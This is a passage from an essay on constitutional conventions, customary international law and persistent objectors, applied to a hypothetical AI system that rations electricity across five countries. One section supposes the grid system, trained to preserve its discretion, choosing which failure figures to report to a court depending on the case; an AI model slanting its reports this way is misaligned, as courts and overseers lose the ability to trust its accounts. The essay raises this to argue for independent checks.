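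Ahmed and colleagues contrast this with Canada's Patriation Reference, which they count as enforcement even though the judges denied enforcing anything. Politicians treated the court as an authority on the convention and changed their plans. By this definition, whether a declaration enforces a convention depends partly on how people respond to it.

In August 2019 Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue, or suspend, Parliament for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. In *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), 11 UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held the suspension unlawful because it frustrated parliamentary sovereignty and the government's accountability to Parliament without justification, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court rules unanimously that the prorogation of Parliament was unlawful* (2019).

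The court presented these as legal principles, but some constitutional lawyers think it was really enforcing a convention that prorogations are short. No statute set a maximum length, and the judges compared the five weeks with normal practice. They also relied on evidence from John Major, a former prime minister, who said he had never known a government to need that long to prepare its programme. The court's defenders can reply that Parliament would not be sovereign if a prime minister could close it indefinitely. This is a good argument for a limit, but it doesn't explain why five weeks was too long.

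Indian courts have gone furthest in enforcing conventions. India's constitution requires the government to "consult" the chief justice before it appoints senior judges. In 1993 Justice Kuldip Singh of the Supreme Court applied Jennings's test and found a convention that the chief justice's recommendation was binding. He saw no reason to deny an established convention the status of law. Senior judges controlled appointments from then on. In 2014 Parliament amended the constitution to give the task to a commission that included the law minister and two "eminent persons", but the court struck down the amendment in 2015.

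Ahmed and colleagues tentatively conclude that India has produced a long-sought example of a convention that has "crystallised" into law. For this to happen, judges must accept the political practice itself as a source of law. Copying a convention's content into a statute does not count, because the statute is then the source of the rule. Ahmed and colleagues rely on four Supreme Court decisions, with none the other way, and admit that this makes India a borderline example.

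### Whether courts should enforce them

In *Enforcing Constitutional Conventions*, Ahmed, Albert and Perry think the Indian court was wrong to treat all conventions as enforceable. A judge who enforced the convention that ministers support cabinet decisions in public would have to settle disputes within the government, and one who enforced ministers' accountability to Parliament would be doing Parliament's job.

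They propose that courts enforce only power-shifting conventions. One of their examples comes from New Zealand, where a defeated government is expected to restrain itself until its successor takes office. In 1984 Prime Minister Robert Muldoon lost an election during a currency crisis and refused to follow the incoming government's urgent advice. They think a court could rightly have stepped in if his own party had not made him give way.

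Ahmed and colleagues answer that judges who enforced conventions would be carrying out a decision already made by the people who run the constitution, whose shared practice shows whom they regard as entitled to the power, rather than deciding for themselves who governs. They think courts could use the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which holds public bodies to their settled practices unless there is a good reason to depart from them. For example, the British tax authority accepted late claims for tax relief from Unilever for many years. When it suddenly insisted on the deadline, Unilever challenged the decision and won. No court had applied the doctrine to conventions when Ahmed and colleagues wrote, so their proposal would extend it.

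In *Conventions in Court*, Vermeule (2013) argues that American courts should recognise and use conventions but not enforce them. He thinks courts can't ignore conventions, because so many statutes take them for granted. In a 2010 case about an accounting board inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, the US Supreme Court objected that both the board's members and the commissioners above them were protected from dismissal. But the commissioners were protected only by convention, not by statute, and the court accepted the convention because both sides did. Vermeule expected that a dismissed commissioner who sued for back pay would still lose, because the convention alone gave no legal claim.

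He objects to enforcement on democratic grounds. Voters who dislike a statute know which legislature can repeal it and can find out who voted for it. A convention usually emerges from the behaviour of many people, so there is no office that voters can ask to replace it. Often the only way to end a convention is to break it and survive the political consequences, and a court that enforced it would make even that harder. A new statute doesn't fully solve the problem, because legislators who override a convention have to breach it first and may suffer politically for doing so.

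Vermeule judges a convention's legitimacy by whether citizens had an accountable way to choose or change it, while Ahmed and colleagues judge it by whether the people who run the constitution accept it. Acceptance by officials is an attractive test when the convention moves power from a monarch to elected ministers, but less so when officials have settled on a convention that suits them and the public has had no say.

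A court ruling can help protect a convention even if the court does not enforce it. Vermeule points out that politicians often disagree about whether a convention exists, and an impartial judgment gives them all the same answer. In the grid example, a ruling could give the five governments the agreed standard they need to resist a breach together.

### Protection for the wrong rule

Under the proposal by Ahmed and colleagues, courts could protect the grid system's mandate but not the hospitals. A convention that published allocations stand would be power-shifting, because it moves the decision from the operators to the system. The hospital exemption only limits how the system may decide, so it shifts no power. An operator that took back control could therefore lose in court, while a hospital that the system had blacked out might have no claim.

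A court could avoid this result by asking whether ministers and parliaments had accepted the mandate, since approvals by control-room staff show little about the views of the people who run a constitution. It could also treat the system's lack of accountability as a good reason not to enforce the convention. But the judge would then be adding a condition that the practice did not contain, which would weaken the claim that judges merely carry out other people's decisions.

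The proposal could also help limit the system. Suppose practice had established that three of the five governments may suspend the system. That convention would shift power too, and a court could enforce it against an operator that kept following the system's allocations after a vote to suspend.

The hospital might do better with the existing doctrine of legitimate expectations. If a public operator has spared it for six years, and the hospital has planned its backup power accordingly, its position resembles Unilever's. But Unilever's victory did not oblige the tax authority to accept late claims forever, and the hospital might win only fair warning before the exemption ended, which would give it time to install generators.

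For the mandate itself, Vermeule's approach is safer. Operators that still accept the system's authority don't need a court to make them follow it. Enforcement would matter only when an operator wanted its decisions back, and it would then stop that operator from withdrawing. A judge could still take the practice into account, for example when deciding whether an operator that changed the allocation without warning had been careless towards its neighbours.

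### Who would be ordered to do what

A judge who decided to protect the hospital would have to address the order to an operator, a ministry or the vendor, because fining the grid system or jailing it for contempt would not be useful. Ahmed and colleagues recommend the least intrusive remedy that will work, which depends on the kind of power involved and on whether the person who broke the rule is willing to comply. If the operator always obeys court rulings, a declaration that the cut would be unlawful may be enough.

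A court could also refuse to give the system's allocation any legal effect. The British judges did this to the prorogation, which Lady Hale, the court's president, compared to a blank sheet of paper. Law & Religion UK's *Breaking news* (2019) reported that Parliament had therefore never been prorogued and could decide for itself what to do next. The remedy worked because a prorogation is a purely legal act, so members could return once it was declared void. A power cut has physical effects, such as a stopped ventilator, that a ruling cannot undo. But the ruling could prevent an operator from defending itself against a claim for damages by arguing that the allocation was binding.

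An order not to carry out the allocation would be more useful, provided it came in time. The hospital's lawyers have the 24-hour notice period to find a judge, who could forbid the operator to disconnect the hospital but let the rest of the list stand. If the hospital needs two megawatts, the operator would still have to cut two megawatts elsewhere, and the judge is in no position to choose the district. The order should therefore require the operator to keep the hospital supplied and let its engineers decide how. If the system controls the switches directly, the order may have to go to the vendor, and a vendor abroad may ignore it unless a court in its own country enforces it.

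Suspending the system's authority altogether would be justified only if the system kept breaking the rule or nobody could correct the fault. The judge would order the operator to stop treating allocations as final, and might delay the order by a month so that engineers could prepare to ration by hand. A court in one of the five countries could normally bind only the operator there. The other four countries would go on using the system, but it would have to plan around a neighbour it no longer controlled, which could cause shortages in those four.

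### When the governor helps to find the rule

All these remedies require the court to know what the rule is. Finding out could mean reading thousands of allocations, complaints and ministerial statements in several languages, and lawyers would be tempted to use a language model. In 2025 two American professors of international law tested how well ChatGPT and Meta AI could identify customary rules. The test produced more than 40 pages of material in under 40 minutes.

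The models did well on the general questions. They concluded that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty, and they rejected a made-up rule that a country's territorial sea extends 15 nautical miles. ChatGPT also found a 2017 Nigerian statute against torture, which a lawyer unfamiliar with Nigeria could easily have missed.

The chatbots did much worse when the professors asked for evidence. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, then wrote that it had no evidence of this. It attributed views on state responsibility to a list of African, Asian and Latin American countries and cited one source for all of them, a report on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa that contained none of those views. Meta AI invented a judgment of the International Court of Justice. When the professors asked ChatGPT how it identified custom,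 it described the textbook search for practice and *opinio juris*, but it had been predicting a likely answer from patterns in its training data, not carrying out that search.

Newer models that can look up documents probably invent fewer sources. But the professors also worried that a model may give more weight to what many people have written than to what governments have done, and better citations won't remove that problem. Governments that realise this could flood the internet with their preferred version of a rule. If lawyers then trust the model's answer, the false version could gradually become the accepted one.

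An AI governor that helped to identify its own rules would have a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a court asks the grid system to summarise its record on hospitals. The system could report its 12 failures as a share of all 2,000 shortages, or only of those that put a hospital at risk. If the vendor had trained the system to preserve its own discretion, it would have reason to use the smaller total in a case about its duties and the larger one in a case about its reliability.

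Human judges can have the same conflict. The Indian judges who identified a convention on judicial appointments found that it gave judges the final decision. They at least had to publish their reasons, and one of the five judges in the 2015 case dissented. A court in the grid example should get the raw records from the operators and the hospitals' own meters, let each side analyse them with a different model, and check the documents those models cite. The grid system could still explain what it did, as any party to a case can, but it should not select the evidence or make the final decision on what the practice requires.

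### Writing the rule down after a breach

Legislators can save the courts much of this work by writing the rule down, which they often do after someone has broken it. In November 1909 the House of Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75, arguing that voters should decide on the new taxes first. The Commons called the rejection a breach of the constitution. The Liberal government lost seats in the January 1910 election but stayed in office with other parties' support, and the Lords then passed the budget.

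The government no longer trusted the convention to restrain the Lords. After a second election in December 1910, it introduced a bill to limit their powers, and the king had promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary. Under this threat the Lords approved the Parliament Act in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114. A bill that dealt only with money could now become law a month after reaching the Lords, whether or not they agreed. They could only delay most other bills.

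The American limit on presidential terms followed a similar course. George Washington left office after two terms, and before 1940 there was a convention that nobody should be elected to more. Vermeule uses Theodore Roosevelt's attempt to return in 1912 to show that the convention's scope was unclear. Roosevelt had served most of one term after President McKinley's assassination and then won one election, so people could disagree about whether he was seeking a second term or a third.

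Franklin Roosevelt plainly broke the convention when he won a third election in 1940, and he won a fourth in 1944. Voters had accepted the breach, but Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947 and the states ratified it in 1951. The amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once, a limit that would have ruled out Theodore Roosevelt in 1912.

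Both texts made the rule more certain and gave future reformers a known procedure for changing it, which partly answers Vermeule's democratic objection. But voters lost the freedom to make an exception. In 1940 they could decide that a war in Europe justified a third term, but allowing one now would require another constitutional amendment. A text can also be narrower than the convention it replaces. Many annual finance bills fall outside the 1911 act's definition because they also deal with other matters, so the Lords' restraint over them still depends on convention. The Twenty-second Amendment restricts election to the presidency, and lawyers still argue about whether a former two-term president could return by succeeding from the vice-presidency.

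Writing a convention into a statute does not always make it enforceable. By the time of the 2017 *Miller* case, Parliament had written into an act the convention that it would "not normally" legislate without Scotland's consent. The judges decided that the act only acknowledged a political convention and did not turn it into a rule for courts to apply. Legislators who want a court to protect hospitals should therefore specify who owes the duty, who can sue and what the court may order.

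AI companies' safety practices have begun to move into statute. Several leading developers had published voluntary frameworks describing how they would test for dangerous abilities and when they would add safeguards, but they could withdraw these commitments. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the company, and it places the duty on the company rather than on the model.

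A statute for the grid could do the same by requiring the operators to keep hospitals supplied and the vendor to maintain the exemption. The legislature would have to decide whether the protection covers a patient on a ventilator at home, and whether the 24-hour notice applies when a power station fails without warning. It would also need to describe the system carefully, because a law that begins "when the system allocates power cuts" could later serve as evidence that the legislature had accepted the system's authority to allocate them. If the legislature wants to protect the hospitals without granting a mandate, it should say that the operators remain responsible for every cut and that nothing in the law gives the system a right to decide.

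## Objection, breach and the loss of unwritten rules

A statute can deny the grid system any right to decide, but only in one country. A government whose neighbours disagree can also object to an unwritten rule while it is forming, and international law gives such objections a definite effect. Breaking the rule is riskier, because a breach can either end the rule or strengthen it, depending on how the rule-breaker explains the breach and how others react.

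### The persistent objector

Under conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's text, a customary rule does not bind a state that objected while the rule was forming, for as long as the state keeps objecting. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. It must state its objection clearly and make it known to other states, so an internal memo does not count. An objection made after the rule exists is too late. According to the United Nations commentary, the state must prove that it qualifies, and the rule binds it as soon as it gives up its objection, even if it never announces the change.

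Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, explains that a state must object repeatedly to be exempt from a customary rule. If the exemption depended only on consent, one clear refusal should be enough, but Green thinks that repetition shows the state is serious. The state must also be consistent. A single explicit statement accepting the rule seems to end the exemption, and so can silence when others would expect an objection. However, stated objections are sufficient even if the state follows the rule for years while making them. Breaking the rule without stating an objection does not exempt the state.

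The doctrine's basis in practice is disputed. Its supporters cite the Fisheries case, among others. Britain also argued in that case that a line closing off a bay could be no longer than ten miles. The International Court of Justice found no such general rule, and added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The Court did not need the second point to decide the case. Maurice Mendelson claimed in 1998 that there was plenty of practice for anyone who looked, but in 2014 the American scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote that no state had ever invoked the doctrine. A substantial minority of the Commission's members had doubts about including it.

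Green, who spent six years studying the doctrine, concludes that states use it more often than they did, but still not much. When states sent the Commission their comments, none objected to including the doctrine, and Switzerland endorsed it while noting that it had never used it. These comments are good evidence that the doctrine exists, but not that it gives much help to a state that relies on it. The United States, for example, long resisted territorial seas wider than three miles, but claimed 12 miles for itself in 1988. The Commission left open whether the doctrine applies to peremptory rules, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart. Most lawyers think that objecting to those rules has no effect.

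### Objecting to the mandate, and to a duty

The country that objected in the first year of the grid example does not currently need this doctrine. Anyone who claims that a custom among only five states applies to that country has to prove that the country accepted the custom.

If 40 countries adopted similar systems and a general custom developed that published allocations stand, the burden of proof would shift to the country to show that it was exempt. One objection six years ago would not be enough. The country would probably lose its exemption if its minister stayed silent at a conference where the other governments reaffirmed the rule. If the minister repeated the objection there, the country could stay outside the mandate even though its operator approved every allocation.

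Conventions have no equivalent exemption. If King Charles had announced at his coronation that he rejected the convention on royal assent, politicians would still have expected him to follow it. Likewise, others would expect the objecting country to follow a convention that formed despite its objection.

Could the system exempt itself from a duty in the same way? Suppose that from the first day the vendor had added a line to every allocation stating that sparing hospitals was voluntary and could end at any time. The objection would be early, clear and public, and after six years it would have been repeated about 2,000 times, which few governments have matched.

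But the doctrine protects states, and under the Commission's conclusions a company's statements do not count as practice. The reason for the doctrine does not apply to the grid system either. States are legally equal and have no common legislature, so each has some claim to protection from rules made by the others. The grid system decides whose electricity is cut, and an exemption would let it keep that authority while escaping a limit on it.

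If all five governments approved allocations for six years without disputing the vendor's line, a court might still infer that they too regarded the exemption as voluntary and that no duty had ever formed. The ministries would be wise to reject the line as soon as they saw it.

### Breaches that confirm a rule and breaches that change it

In the Nicaragua case, the United States defended its use of force as collective self-defence, an accepted exception to the ban on force. The International Court of Justice rejected the defence, but explained that a state confirms a rule when it justifies its conduct by an exception within that rule, whether or not the excuse is a good one. Claiming a new right, however, may help to change the law if other states share the claim. The United States had given political reasons for intervening in Nicaragua but had not claimed a new legal right to intervene,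 so its conduct left the rule unchanged.

Suppose the grid system cuts off a hospital, and the vendor writes to the five governments that a transmission line failed and no other cut could have saved the network. By giving that explanation, the vendor treats the hospital rule as binding. If the vendor instead writes that hospitals now have the same priority as other customers, it is proposing a different rule, and the governments' answers will decide what happens to the old one. If they go long enough without either protesting or adopting the proposal, the old rule disappears, nothing replaces it, and sparing hospitals becomes a usage again.

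The law on suing foreign states shows how a series of departures can replace a rule. In the nineteenth century many courts gave foreign states absolute immunity, refusing to hear any case against them, although lawyers still argue about how general this practice was. Courts in Italy and Belgium began to allow claims over commercial dealings, such as a contract to buy railway equipment. As governments did more business, more countries adopted this restrictive form of immunity. The US State Department announced its change of policy in 1952, Congress passed a statute in 1976, and Britain followed in 1978. China held to absolute immunity until a new law took effect in January 2024, but its opposition had not stopped American courts from hearing commercial claims against it under the 1976 statute.

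For *How Does Customary International Law Change?* (2015), the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier and the political scientist Erik Voeten compiled data on when countries switched, and found that a country's decision depended partly on what others had already done. They argue that a government considering a breach has to ask whether others will copy it, so it has a reason to keep a rule it values even if nobody would punish the breach. The growth of state-owned trade in many countries at once could also explain part of the pattern. Either way, each government had to make its own decision and could see how earlier changes had turned out.

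Some departures from a customary rule fail. In 2004 Italy's highest court let Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported for forced labour in 1944, sue Germany for compensation. Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice, which examined national judgments, statutes and government positions. It found almost no support for an exception to state immunity for such war crimes, and in 2012 it ruled against Italy by 12 votes to 3. Ferrini's moral case was much stronger than that of an unpaid railway supplier, but too few states had accepted the exception he needed.

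### The House of Lords and the assisted dying bill

It can be hard to tell whether anyone has broken a convention, because the two sides may disagree about whether it exists. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to end their lives. In the Lords, peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments, believed to be a record for a backbencher's bill (AP, *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales*, 2026). Seven peers tabled or sponsored more than 800 of them (Clarke, *Assisted dying will not become law after time runs out*, 2026). The bill ran out of time in April 2026 without a final vote.

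Kim Leadbeater, who sponsored Britain's assisted dying bill, said that the Lords had gone beyond their traditional role of refining legislation, according to Anews' *British plan to legalise assisted dying falters in parliamentary tug-of-war* (2026). Lord Falconer, who led the bill in the Lords, had suggested that peers must uphold what the Commons had decided. Da Costa, in *Why the Lords doesn’t have to accept the Assisted Dying Bill*, called Falconer's view a novel interpretation.

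Da Costa was right about a rule that broad. England and Fox (2025), in *The assisted dying bill*, explain that the established rule, the Salisbury convention, protects government bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. The assisted dying bill was neither a government bill nor a manifesto promise. Public Law for Everyone's *The fall of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) adds that many MPs had voted for the bill assuming the Lords would examine it further.

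Falconer also complained more narrowly that a small minority had refused to cooperate "as we normally do" to keep debate proportionate. Public Law for Everyone accepts that peers could have been less obstructive and let the bill reach a vote. There is a good reason for such a rule, but the precedents give it little support. England and Fox report that peers tabled 183 amendments to a 13-clause assisted dying bill in 2014, and that the House considered only 16 in two days. In 2023 a small group tabled 64 amendments to a three-page bill on hunting trophies and insisted on debating each separately. The House dealt with five, and the bill got no further.

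Some MPs had already proposed a motion in February 2026 saying that such tactics strengthened the case for abolishing the Lords, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. The legal remedy was the Parliament Act, which the Commons could have used if it had passed an identical bill in the next session and the Lords had blocked that too. Parliament had used this procedure only seven times since 1911, and never for a backbencher's bill. England and Fox (2026) suggested in a second briefing, *The assisted dying bill*, that the government would arguably have had a constitutional responsibility to provide the necessary time, even while staying neutral on the bill.

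Nobody had to test that suggestion, because the Commons rejected a near-identical bill on 11 September 2026 (PoliticsHome, *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill*, 2026). The vote was 286 to 270 (LBC, *Assisted dying bill rejected by MPs*). Supporters of the Lords can say that the delay let MPs think again. But the vote did not settle whether peers had been entitled to cause the delay, and peers who want to stop another backbencher's bill this way now have a further precedent.

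### The heads of American agencies

In the United States, a president openly rejected a convention that his predecessors had mostly respected. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the heads of some independent agencies from dismissal without good cause. In *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), Vermeule argued that these statutes explained less about agency independence than lawyers supposed, because convention also protected officials whose statutes had no such clause, including the securities commissioners.

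In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose statute has no provision on dismissal. He also dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, whose statute permitted dismissal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. An executive order in February placed independent agencies under closer White House supervision, on the ground that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Trump was challenging the rule that a president needs a reason to dismiss such officials. If he had accused them of misconduct, he would have confirmed that rule.

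The Supreme Court let Wilcox's dismissal take effect in May 2025 while her case continued, and did the same for members of two other agencies that July and September. It described the Federal Reserve as a special case, and Lisa Cook, a governor there whom Trump had tried to dismiss, was still in office when the court heard her case in January 2026. The 2025 orders were provisional and concerned statutory protections, but an official protected only by convention can hardly expect more from a court than one protected by statute.

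Vermeule's evidence does not fully prove that earlier presidents felt bound, since they may have thought that dismissals would be too politically damaging. *A Theory of Constitutional Norms*, a Michigan Law Review article, helps to explain why such restraint is hard to rebuild. It argues that an unwritten norm is only one of several ways to put a constitutional principle into practice, and that once that norm collapses, people can imagine the alternatives. A later president could leave every commissioner in office, but people would still remember that dismissing them had been possible.

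### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company's promise can look like a convention before any other party is involved. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

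This was probably not a breach of convention, because there was no established practice of pausing. Other developers had published safety frameworks, but none was known to have stopped training because of such a pledge. Anthropic also did not have to deny that a convention existed, since it could rewrite its own policy. California's law on safety frameworks requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, but does not require it to keep the old promise.

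The withdrawal would have been a breach if several developers had already paused under similar pledges and criticised any company that did not. The grid vendor's promise to spare hospitals is just as easy to withdraw until operators and governments treat it as something the vendor owes them.

### A hundred departures in one winter

Customary law usually changes slowly, partly because many governments have to act and respond. The grid system can produce a new pattern much faster. Suppose an update in November shortens the notice before each cut from 24 hours to 18. The system then gives 18 hours' notice in all 100 shortages that winter, and nobody protests.

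The vendor's lawyers could argue that the rule has changed. All five governments could read the published times, the districts lost six hours of preparation time, and the last 100 allocations were perfectly consistent. A lawyer for the districts would answer that 100 short notices out of 2,100 is less than 5 percent, and that all of them came from a single decision by the vendor to change one program.

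The districts have the better argument. Dozens of countries abandoned absolute immunity through separate decisions, so their number was evidence of wide acceptance. But the number of short notices mostly reflects how often electricity ran out. If the five energy ministers meet every three months and there is about one shortage a day, some 90 departures will occur before they can discuss the first.

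The explanations given at the time would be more informative than the number of departures. If the system logs each short notice as an exception caused by late weather forecasts, the 24-hour rule is still in force, and 100 exceptions in a row are a reason to fix the forecasts. If the vendor announces 18 hours as the new standard, the ministers discuss it in February, and the operators then put 18 hours in their manuals, the rule has probably changed, even if there were only ten departures.

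Speed also makes it harder to object in time. If 100 allocations could create a rule by March, a government that needed a year to consult its parliament would miss its chance. Time should therefore be measured by how many real opportunities governments have had to respond. The five governments could protect themselves by declaring in advance that no departure changes the rules on hospitals or notice unless their ministers approve the change at a meeting. Useful improvements would sometimes have to wait three months. That delay seems acceptable for those two rules, but not for the order in which the system lists the districts, because nobody cares about that order.

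Without such a declaration, the new pattern could spread by itself to a replacement model that learned from the most recent winter's records, which would all show 18 hours' notice and no complaints.

### Whether a new model inherits the old one's duties

In international law, a state's obligations survive a change of government. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell in 1919, and the next government annulled his contracts. Britain brought claims on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held in 1923 that Tinoco's government could bind the state even though Britain had never recognised that government. The claims failed for other reasons; the bank, for instance, had known that its money was for Tinoco's personal use.

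The duties of an office also pass to the next holder. The convention on royal assent applied to Charles when he became king in September 2022, without his having to accept it first. By analogy, the hospital duty attaches to the job of rationing electricity, and a replacement model would have to spare hospitals from its first allocation onward. Otherwise a vendor could escape every duty by releasing a new version. If the system is merely an instrument of the states and their operators, the duty belongs to them, and buying new software does not release them from it. They would also still owe compensation for a hospital that the old model had blacked out.

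An objection carries over in the same way. If the country that objected in the first year elects a new government, the objection stands until that government drops it. A single speech accepting the system's authority could be enough to drop it.

The mandate is harder for a new model to inherit. Like Rex's son in Hart's example, the model needs a rule that gives authority to whoever holds the office, and the five countries have no rule about which program holds it. Until they agree on one, the new model would take on the old model's duties without a settled claim to its authority. A vendor that thinks this unfair can ask the governments to accept the new model before installing it.

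The analogy with an office is less helpful when the job changes. If engineers took over rationing after the system failed, they would still owe the hospitals their supply, because that duty falls on whoever decides the cuts. But the system could give the 24-hour notice because it forecast shortages a day ahead, and engineers working from a printed rota might know only six hours in advance. Holding them to the full 24 hours would make the system harder to replace, so the duty should probably shrink to as much warning as they can give.
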